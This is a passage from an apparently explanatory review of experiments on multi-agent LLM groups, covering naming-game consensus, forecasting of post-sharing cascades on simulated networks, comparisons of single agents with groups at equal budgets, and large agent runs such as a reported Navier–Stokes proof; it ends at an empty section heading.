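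However, the researchers found these thresholds by simulation, using only measurements of single agents and the rules of the game. The thresholds fit the definition of weak emergence, and the simulation took far less computation than running the real groups. A forecaster could have computed the tipping sizes from the table, though they could not have guessed them from a few small groups.

For very large groups, the team also derived a mean-field equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

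dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The first term removes agents that leave state k, and the sum adds those that arrive. A consensus is a state in which every agent's memory contains only the same one word. It is stable if the group returns to it after a few agents stray. For most models and word pairs, one or both consensuses were stable. When both were, the path from empty memories determined which one a large group reached. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, so the equation implies that a large group will never agree. Large simulated groups did stay mixed.

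The equation describes infinitely large groups, so it does not give the tipping sizes. The older naming-game model, in which each agent has a fixed bias, failed to predict some of the effects. It can amplify a preference but cannot create or reverse one, because its agents' biases do not depend on what they remember. The team could predict the results accurately only after measuring how these particular models respond to their memories.

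The effect of group size also depends on what agents can see. In De Marzo's experiments, larger groups found it harder to agree, whereas most of Flint's groups became more certain to agree on a particular word as they grew. De Marzo's agents saw a list of the entire group and followed the majority less closely as the list grew, while Flint's saw only one partner at a time. A rule such as "large groups of agents converge" is therefore a poor basis for a forecast unless we know how the agents communicate.

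### Sharing posts on a network

In all of these experiments, every agent could meet or see every other. Agents on a real network have only particular contacts, which can change the outcome. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that some Llama groups that had failed to agree on "young" or "old" could do so on networks where agents had similar numbers of contacts. When they left the number of contacts the same but kept changing who the contacts were, none of the 300 runs in any condition reached agreement. Agreement on these networks therefore depended on agents keeping the same contacts, which a theory that pairs everyone at random leaves out.

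In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (November 2026), Baumann and Starnini tested predictions on networks in the most detail. They simulated a social network of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. A random fraction of the agents, called the seed, started by sharing a political post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the agent received a prompt with the number who supported it, then chose whether to share it too. An agent that declined could choose again if the number rose, but an agent that shared could not undo it. The agents had no memory of earlier decisions.

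The four posts called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police, and a right for everybody to own a gun. The researchers tried each post on three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third had an average close to six, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155. The researchers ran 100 live cascades for each combination of post, network and seed size.

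#### Measuring one agent

To predict these cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when asked once and told that m of its k contacts have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, with the same prompt as in the live cascades. This took about two million queries per post.

The response depended on more than the fraction of contacts who had shared. An agent told that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post shared it at most 1% of the time. With 20 of 100, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The prompt states both numbers, so the model can respond to the fraction, the count or some mixture of them. The following figures show how many contacts had to share before an agent was as likely to share as not:

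| Contacts the agent has | Share of them needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | About 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | About 12–18 |

The percentages and the numbers in the last column both change from row to row, so neither the fraction of contacts who share nor the number of sharers alone determines whether an agent is persuaded. Agents with more contacts need more sharers, but those sharers make up a smaller fraction of their contacts. Two sharers are too few to persuade an agent with ten contacts, while 20 can be enough for an agent with 100, even though the fraction is 20% in both cases.

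#### Allowing for repeated exposure

An agent may get several chances to share, so the probability that it eventually shares depends on f at each of them. As an invented example, suppose an agent has three contacts and shares with probability 0.1 when one of them has shared, 0.4 when two have and 0.8 when all three have. The agent declines the first time with probability 0.9. It declines both of the first two times with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the probability that it has shared by then is 0.46. It declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108, so the probability that it eventually shares is about 0.89.

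In general, the probability that an agent has shared by the time m of its k contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

This number depends on how many contacts have shared but not on the order they shared in. It also widens the gap between the two agents in the earlier example, because the one with 20 sharing contacts has had 20 chances to share and the one with 2 has had only 2.

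#### From one agent to a network

Mean-field theory turns F into a forecast for the whole network. Suppose that every agent has three contacts, responds as in the invented example, and has a 10% chance of being in the seed. Let q be the chance that an agent's contact shares the post without any influence from that agent. The contact either belongs to the seed or responds to its two other contacts, each of whom shares with the same chance q. Exactly one of those two shares with probability 2q(1 − q), and both share with probability q², so

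q = 0.1 + 0.9 × [2q(1 − q) × 0.1 + q² × 0.46]

The smallest solution is about 0.127. Repeating the calculation for an agent with all three of its contacts gives a final share of about 14.5%, so the post spreads a little beyond the seed and stops. With other responses, there can be a tipping point at which a slightly larger seed makes the small solution disappear and the forecast jumps to a much larger cascade.

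The theory closely matched most of the live cascades when it used the measured responses and the actual mix of contact numbers. Baumann and Starnini defined the tipping point as the seed size at which a post reaches half the agents. On the random network with an average of five contacts, the theory predicted tipping points between 5.8% and 21.1% of agents, depending on the post, and the live results ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%. The fit was slightly worse on the network with hubs, where the predicted range was 4.4% to 13.3% and the live range was 5.6% to 14.7%.

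#### Ignoring the number of contacts

Baumann and Starnini then repeated the forecasts with a single response curve for every agent. They averaged the measured responses over all the contact numbers that occurred in the network, and kept only the fraction of contacts who had shared. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the final shares predicted by this curve and by the full measurements:

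| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 12.6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| Stop migration | 7.5 | 7.2 | 36.3 |
| Defund the police | 1.3 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| Right to own a gun | 18.2 | 3.6 | 14.8 |

Except for the gun post, the errors are largest on the network with hubs. Only 11% of agents there have ten or more contacts, but the forecast gives equal weight to every contact number that occurs, so numbers of ten or more make up 94% of the average. The forecast therefore treats ordinary agents almost as if they were hubs. Hubs share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, so the forecast predicts that posts will take off from far too small a seed.

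The averaged curve can also underestimate sharing, as it did for the gun post. An agent with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time after one of them had shared it, but the averaged curve gave 45%. On the sparsest network, where most agents have few contacts, the averaged curve therefore failed to predict a large cascade. The full measurements predicted that a seed of about 1.6% would be enough for the post to reach about 73% of agents.

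A plain average is a rather weak baseline, and a forecaster could choose a better one. Weighting each contact number by how often a cascade reaches agents with that number reduced the average error from 14.0 to 7.6 points, but it did not eliminate the error for any post or network and increased it in three of the twelve cases. Using only the response of an agent with 155 contacts, to imitate a measurement in one large group, also failed badly. Every post took off from the smallest seed when the response was applied as a fraction, and posts hardly spread at all when it was applied as a count.

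#### Where the forecast was less accurate

The post about defunding the police matched the predictions less well than the others did. Live agents spread it slightly earlier than their measured responses predicted, and on both random networks the results were closer to the averaged forecast than to the full one. The two forecasts differ by only 1.3 points on the sparser network, so the result there means little, but they differ by 6.8 points on the denser one. The post about limiting migration showed a smaller gap in the same direction. These gaps are puzzling because the live agents received the same prompts as the agents in the measurement. Small errors in measuring f matter most near a tipping point, which might explain some of the difference.

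Each agent received only the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured its response to every relevant combination, so the otherwise close match was expected, as Baumann and Starnini say. The failure of the simpler forecasts is more informative because it shows that even a careful measurement of a single agent can mislead if it leaves out one number that the agent responds to.

### From simple choices to abilities

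Measuring an agent's behavior in every context quickly becomes impractical when agents have more options or more text to read. The two-word naming game has 1,365 memory states, but the original version with ten letters has about ten billion, because each encounter has 100 possible outcomes instead of four. An agent that writes software may read thousands of lines of text and will probably never see exactly the same text twice. Forecasters would have to find a few features of the text that determine what the agent does next, which is the same problem as finding a good coarse-graining.

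There is some evidence that a group's opinions can be predicted when its agents exchange ordinary language. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) ran over 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents with different personas or expertise, which sent each other short written arguments about maths problems and political statements. It then fitted a model like De Marzo's to the observed changes of opinion. Given only the agents' starting opinions, the model predicted later opinions on new questions better than standard alternatives did, and it also worked on types of network it had not been fitted to. The model ignored the wording of the arguments and used only who agreed with whom. But it was fitted to whole groups, so a forecaster would need to observe some groups first.

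These experiments are strong evidence that the behavior of a large group of agents can sometimes be predicted. Forecasts succeeded for populations of up to 1,000 live agents when researchers had measured single agents in the situations they would face. But most of the models were old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently, so they would need their own measurements.

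The experiments also provide little evidence about capability. A group that settles on M has done no better than one that settles on Q, and the share of agents a post reaches, even 73%, does not measure success at a task. El and colleagues came closest to measuring an ability. They found that discussion improved groups' accuracy on maths problems on average, but their agents only had to choose between two given answers. When agents write a program or a proof together, their options are not listed in advance, and one agent's unusual idea can matter more than the average of the others' ideas. To predict a group's success from single agents in the same way, a researcher would have to know how likely an agent is to make progress from each state the shared work might reach, including states that no one has yet seen.

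## Experiments on whether more agents solve harder tasks

A forecaster who wants to know whether a group of agents will complete a hard task can start by measuring how often one agent completes it alone. This is much easier to measure than how an agent performs in every state that a program or proof might pass through before it is finished, which nobody can test in full.

### Forecasts from a single agent's success rate

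Suppose that an agent solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and that a perfect checker can recognise a correct answer. If n agents try independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With 50 agents, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The agents don't need to exchange a single message.

The forecast fails if 5% isn't the agent's chance of solving each task. Developers usually report the share of a set of tasks that an agent solves. An agent that always solves five tasks out of a hundred and never solves the others also scores 5%, but 50 attempts at every task would leave its score at 5%. Most sets of tasks probably lie between these extremes. To find out where, a forecaster has to run the agent many times on each task, because the average score can be the same in both cases.

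If there is no checker, the agents need another way to choose an answer, such as a majority vote. Suppose eleven agents each have a 60% chance of picking the right one of two answers. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, no better than a single agent. Voting can also lower accuracy on hard questions that each agent usually gets wrong. If each agent is right 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time.

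Economists have a similar rule of thumb for time. A group of n workers finishes a job about n^λ times as fast as one worker, where λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides. A λ of 1 means that a hundred workers are a hundred times as fast. Toby Ord of Oxford University, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to economists' estimates for human teams. A hundred agents would then be 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but would use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours. Duplication is one reason for the loss. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two research teams that describe the same new algorithm achieve little more than one team would.

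The time rule assumes that one agent would eventually finish the job, so a forecaster can't use it to predict whether a group will finish a job that one agent never would.

### Five arrangements on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group:

- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
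- In a centralised group, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised group, agents debate as equals over several rounds.
- A hybrid group has a lead agent, but its helpers can also message each other.

The newest version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one arrangement of agents and one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and total computation, so each agent in a group had less computation than an agent working alone.

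The table shows how the groups' success rates differed from the single agent's. The changes are relative, so +81% on the finance tasks means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
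| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all benchmarks and kinds of group, using several agents instead of one changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but the effect varied widely by task. The finance tasks were easy to divide because one agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third worked out how the merger would affect the business. A single agent did these things in turn and covered less. Crafting a wall in Minecraft only requires looking up the recipe, putting six blocks on the grid and crafting. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only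 the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used tokens the group needed for reasoning.

The independent groups did worst on five of the six benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the formula for independent tries, because the groups had no checker to pick out the best answer and their members shared one agent's budget. In the Google Research blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) reported that such groups amplified errors 17.2 times. That figure measures extra work in the agents' logs, not how often they failed. On average, the independent groups failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents.

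Other comparisons on equal budgets have also favoured single agents or found no difference. A Stanford team compared a single agent with five kinds of group on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions, and the single agent was almost always best or tied for best, according to The Decoder's *When teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) also found a tie, and the single agent and the group still both scored 73.9% when the group had two to three times as much computation.

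### How well a formula predicts the result

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and measurements of how the agents coordinated. They judged it by R², the share of the variation in results that the formula accounts for:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the formula) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

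In the original version, which had 180 configurations on four benchmarks, the formula's R² was 0.513, so it left almost half the variance unexplained. R² makes the formula look more accurate than it is because it uses squared errors. The typical error is still √0.487, or about 70%, of the error from always guessing the average. If success rates typically lie 20 points from the average, the formula would typically miss by about 14.

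The fit got worse when Kim and colleagues added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. R² on held-out configurations is now 0.373, and the typical error in the same example is 16 points. R² rises to 0.413 if the formula rates each model by its own single-agent results on these benchmarks instead of by a general intelligence index. A simpler formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The detailed coordination measurements therefore hardly improve the forecast, though they may still help explain what happened.

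The formula is much better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula that used only the models' ability. Kim and Liu reported the original version of this result as 87% of "unseen task configurations". But the held-out configurations came from benchmarks the formula had already been fitted to, so the result is not evidence that it would work on a new kind of task. When Kim and colleagues left a whole benchmark out of the fitting, absolute success rates were hard to predict.

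They also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the two added benchmarks, the rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The exact threshold is less certain than this suggests, because it is a ratio of two fitted numbers, 0.040 and 0.236, and the 95% interval for the smaller number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Workbench is also an exception on average, since decentralised groups did slightly better there even though the single agent scored 63%. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law.

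### Groups whose members make the same mistakes

The voting forecast depends on how independent the agents' errors are, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposed counting "effective channels" instead of agents. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way make up one channel, and two that reason differently make up two. If each new channel has a chance α of uncovering evidence that the others missed, K channels together recover on average at least this share of the available information about the answer:

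1 − (1 − α)ᴷ

With an α of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum recovery is 50% for one channel, 75% for two and 94% for four. Sixteen copies that amount to two channels would therefore have a lower minimum than four agents different enough to count as four channels.

Yang and colleagues tested groups of agents on seven benchmarks, using three small models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. As identical agents were added, scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the most favourable comparisons, two agents that differed in model, instructions or other settings matched or beat 16 identical ones. Changing only the agents' personas had a smaller effect. On a set of school maths problems, groups that voted on answers scored 86.5% with two agents and 89.7% with 16 when all the agents had the same persona. With different personas, the scores were 87.3% and 92.1%, so two agents with different personas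 still scored lower than 16 with the same one.

Kim and colleagues found less benefit from variety. When they mixed stronger and weaker models under a lead agent, the groups scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made only of the stronger model. Mixing raised the scores of debating groups by 2 points. The two studies are probably compatible. Yang's models were of similar size, so mixing them sacrificed little ability, whereas Kim's mixtures replaced strong agents with weak ones.

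Yang and colleagues' method estimates the number of channels from the agents' outputs, without needing the correct answers. A forecaster could therefore run a few agents on new questions, see how much their reasoning varies, and judge whether more agents are worth adding. The method is less useful for long projects, where agents build on earlier work instead of voting on an answer.

### More agents and more computation

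When total computation is fixed, each extra agent leaves less for the others. Kim and colleagues estimated that a group of ten would need about 157 turns of reasoning where a single agent needs seven, and concluded that agents in groups of more than three or four have too little computation left for reasoning. Companies that run large groups usually also increase the total computation.

Anthropic compared different numbers of agents in a test described in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and performance report that accompanied the model. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came between one agent and 10. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Ord's exponent fits this pattern, though he estimated it for another company's model. It implies that 100 agents work three to five times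 as fast as 10, so 10 agents would need 6 to 10 hours to match what 100 do in two.

Groups with extra computation can also help where a single agent already does well. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone, far above Kim's 45% threshold, and 93.3% as a group, according to figures in R&D World (2026). The gain may come partly from the extra tokens that Anthropic's groups typically use. *AutoSwarm* (2026) reported gains of 10 to 15 percentage points on long command-line tasks with three different models, but those figures are averages of only two runs.

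OpenAI's gene study is an extreme case of dividing work. OpenAI worked with the biotechnology firm PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research on data from about 8 million mouse brain cells in which researchers had disrupted various genes. Nearly 2,000 agents each examined the effects of one disruption and searched the scientific literature for explanations. The team then combined the reports. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, the whole process took 32 minutes, and OpenAI estimated that people working through the disruptions one by one would need months to a year.

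The team also gave the job to a single agent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reported that at the largest workload, the single agent cited 11 references and the group cited more than 700. Biologists compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the group's report in 75% of their reviews and the single agent's in 16.7%, with the rest tied, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026).

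This result is useful for biologists but provides little evidence about whether a group can solve harder problems. The group cited far more sources because it could read far more, which was predictable from how the work was divided. The biologists judged which reports they preferred, and nobody yet knows which of the proposed explanations are correct. One explanation, which still needs to be tested in the laboratory, was that disrupting DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare disease resembling Parkinson's, might interfere with how neurons transport cholesterol.

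### Groups that beat longer solo runs

The best evidence that groups add more than speed comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, 17 September 2026). It compared groups of agents with the best result from an equal number of agents working independently. The agents in a group were identical and had no leader or assigned roles. Each had to choose an approach that no other had claimed. They recorded their findings, failures and scores in shared files, and were told to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

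The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small grid games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes any of the games alone. On each game, they ran a single agent 64 times, a group of three 20 times, and a group of five 20 times. Each agent had the same limit on its actions whether it was alone or in a group.

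| Game | Games finished by the best of five independent agents | Games finished by a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 25 | 2.2% | 8.0% |

It would take 33 independent agents to match the average for groups of five, and 13 to match the average for groups of three. Two games, FT09 and LP85, account for 87% of the advantage of groups of five, so these numbers could be very different on another set of games.

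Only groups finished the game LP85. They succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, while single agents failed all 64 of theirs. Having more tries probably does not explain the difference. If a single agent's true success rate were above about 4.6%, 64 straight failures would be unlikely, and even at 4.6%, at least one of five independent tries would succeed only 21% of the time. More actions did not close the gap either. When Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number, its success rate on LP85 never rose above 10% on any level, while groups of five still cleared level 5 in 90% of runs.

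A simplified calculation shows how sharing can have such a large effect. Suppose a game has eight levels, and an agent has an even chance of clearing each one. It finishes the game with probability 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, and at least one of five independent agents finishes about 2% of the time. Now suppose any agent that clears a level tells the others how. The group gets stuck only if all five fail on the same level, so it finishes with probability (1 − 0.5⁵)⁸, or about 78%.

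In this calculation, one agent with five independent tries at every level would do as well as the group. The real agent that was given five times as many actions did much worse, which suggests that its later tries were not independent of its earlier ones, perhaps because it kept returning to the same wrong idea about the rules. A group can make fresh attempts and build on shared progress, while a long solo run can only build on its own progress and separate agents can only make fresh attempts.

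The calculation also suggests how someone might have predicted the result on LP85. The usual solo tests gave no data on the later levels because no single agent reached them. A forecaster would have had to start single agents on those levels, with notes on how to clear the earlier ones. Group size also mattered. Groups of five finished LP85 in 65% of their runs, while groups of three finished it in at most a quarter, because they won only five times on all the games other than FT09, which they finished in 18 of 20 runs.

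#### Packing shapes and shrinking a program

Park and colleagues found similar advantages on two research problems. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The researchers ran 60 single agents and 20 groups of three for three hours, so each setup used 180 agent-hours. The best group filled 94.5% of the area on average, and the best single agent filled 88.3%. Another team had set the previous record of 89.4% with four agents.

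The logs of the winning run show agents building on each other's ideas. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and the score barely improved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The strongest single agent also tried maximising contact but did not get as far in three hours.

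These are the best runs out of many, so they give little idea of what a typical group would achieve. Groups of four that had up to 72 hours did not beat the three-hour record, though someone who had seen that record would probably have expected them to. They reached 92.2% with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and 91.0% with Sonnet 4.6, which still beat the single agents. Park and colleagues attribute the lower scores to having run only two such groups with each model.

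The second problem was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working as a group for 96 hours wrote one of 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best-known human solution was 2,461. The group was behind for about the first hour. Later, one agent found a design that reused a small piece of network nine times, and within ten minutes the other three had adopted it and begun improving different parts.

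#### When sharing did not help

The advantage disappeared when the agents had too few actions or tokens. When Park and colleagues divided a single agent's normal action limit among five agents, the group no longer got past the first level of LP85 and did worse than one agent with the same total limit. Across all the games, independent agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens.

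This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Kim's results. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens per trial for the whole group, around a hundredth of what each agent used in the games before communication began to help. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Kim's groups probably had budgets so small that messages used more tokens than they were worth. Their results are still a good guide to short tasks.

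Groups also need a reliable way to tell whether they are making progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents can't always tell which of two partial solutions is better, pairs that communicated did no better than two independent agents. In the games and the two research problems, agents could tell which ideas were worth copying by whether they cleared a level or how they scored. Without this feedback, bad ideas may spread through a group as easily as good ones.

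### New abilities or only speed

Groups mostly add speed and coverage, but on some long tasks, most clearly the game LP85, they also finish work that a single agent doesn't finish even with the same total budget. This ability was new only for the model tested, since Park and colleagues note that more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on these games. A group of weaker agents may therefore show early what a stronger single agent will soon be able to do, although one game is not enough to establish this.

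A group can beat a long solo run without its members gaining anything from each other. On a machine-learning problem in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), single agents averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours scored 57.4, while the better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6, so almost all of the benefit came from having a second attempt. With a total of 120 agent-hours, pairs that communicated scored 75.5 and separate agents scored 71.4, but there were only ten such pairs, and a fitted curve put them slightly behind. An experiment can show that communication adds an ability only if it includes both a longer solo run and a set of independent runs, as Park's did.

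The gains also vary between tasks that look alike. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a group and a single agent each spent $300 making the same software faster. The group made it 2.13 times as fast and the single agent 1.65 times. In a second project, the two were close after each spent $200. The single agent was ahead on the workload it had optimised for, and the group was ahead on two others that neither had seen.

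Groups do not always help most on the hardest tasks. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that groups wrote better programs than single agents, at a higher cost, but gained most on easy tasks. In Park's games, however, the groups' advantage over independent agents grew toward the end, from 1.2-fold with five levels left to 3.6-fold at the finish. The results may differ because the games confirm each step, so agents can safely build on it, while a half-written program gives less reliable feedback.

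Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents mainly help solve problems faster, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. The Opus 5.5 results support this for groups of more than ten. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, told an interviewer that he would give the group less than 10% of the credit for the results of the company's 10,000-agent mathematics run, because the underlying model was so strong. Park's results are the main evidence on the other side, but they come from groups of at most five, so they don't show that hundreds of agents could solve problems that five could not.

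A group's speed can let it meet deadlines that a single agent would miss. With a λ of 0.6, a hundred agents finish in one day what would take a single agent 16 days. That difference can determine whether a security flaw is fixed before an attacker finds it. A forecast of what a group can do therefore needs to specify how much time the group has as well as how much computation.

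## What very large runs have shown

Companies have run far larger groups of agents than most controlled experiments include. These runs are like medical case reports of a single patient who recovered after an unusual treatment. Such a report can establish that recovery is possible, but measuring how much the treatment contributed requires a comparison with similar untreated patients. Researchers would likewise need to compare a large run with a single agent, or with the same number of agents working separately, using the same total computation.

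### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side adds up the forces on it, so this is Newton's second law. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed.

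For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, offering $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats (B). Statements C and D say that a flow with a smooth start and a smooth outside force can break down, in unlimited space (C) or in repeating space (D).

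OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of statements C and D of the problem, which say that smooth solutions can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The centre of the vortex shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite. The proof doesn't settle statements A or B, which assume no outside force.

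#### What people expected

Scientific American described the problem as one that people thought was far beyond existing mathematics. Specialists had become more hopeful, at least about finding a singularity. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that nobody believed in one ten years ago. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found that a fluid without viscosity can break down inside a cylinder. (Without viscosity, the Navier–Stokes equations become the simpler Euler equations.)

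By 2023, Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had produced singularities in the Euler equations without a cylinder or any other boundary. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. The combined force was not smooth, so their method did not meet the prize's requirements. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's proof relied heavily on this work. A forecaster who knew of it could have asked whether agents would find a way to make the force smooth, a much narrower question than whether AI could solve a Millennium problem.

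OpenAI's account contains no forecast made before the work began. The company started on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and assigned groups of agents to all six that were still open. It also gave them some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can break down without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the equations can. OpenAI says this result "surprised us".

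OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. The people watching had not foreseen the Euler result, but after seeing it they correctly judged where to look next. This is some evidence that a smaller run on a related problem helps people forecast a larger one, although OpenAI described its reasoning only after the run had succeeded.

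#### What happened

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Each of the 10,000 agents averaged roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens. That is about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book, for every message sent, so the agents evidently did most of their work between messages. The messages may still have mattered, since a single good idea could have redirected thousands of agents.

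People also steered the run. They told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a singularity, and they encouraged different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The winning group had this help. OpenAI also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

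Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project, said the computation cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

### How much the 10,000 agents contributed

Noam Brown gives the multi-agent set-up less than 10% of the credit and said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. According to Understanding AI, 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried a smaller group because running thousands of agents is expensive. Brown works on groups of agents himself, which makes his low estimate of their contribution more credible, though OpenAI sells models and so also benefits when the model gets the credit.

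His percentage is hard to interpret because speed and ability are different contributions. If one agent would have found the proof in three years, the group wasn't needed to find it but would deserve nearly all the credit for finding it within four days.

Toby Ord estimates that a group's speed grows as the number of agents raised to a power of 0.5 to 0.7. By this rough estimate, a single agent would need between one and six years to do what 10,000 agents did in 88 hours. A group of 1,000 would need 12 to 18 days and use only a third to a half as many agent-hours as the 10,000. But Ord estimated the exponent for a different model, and nobody knows whether a single agent would eventually succeed, as the formula assumes.

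A solo baseline at matched compute isn't feasible here, because one agent writing at the same speed as the group's members would need about 100 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Researchers could instead run 10,000 agents that cannot exchange messages, or several smaller groups. They would also need to run GPT-6 Astra in the same arrangement to find out how much of the result came from the new model, and run a group without human guidance to find out how much came from that guidance.

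#### A rival effort with far fewer agents

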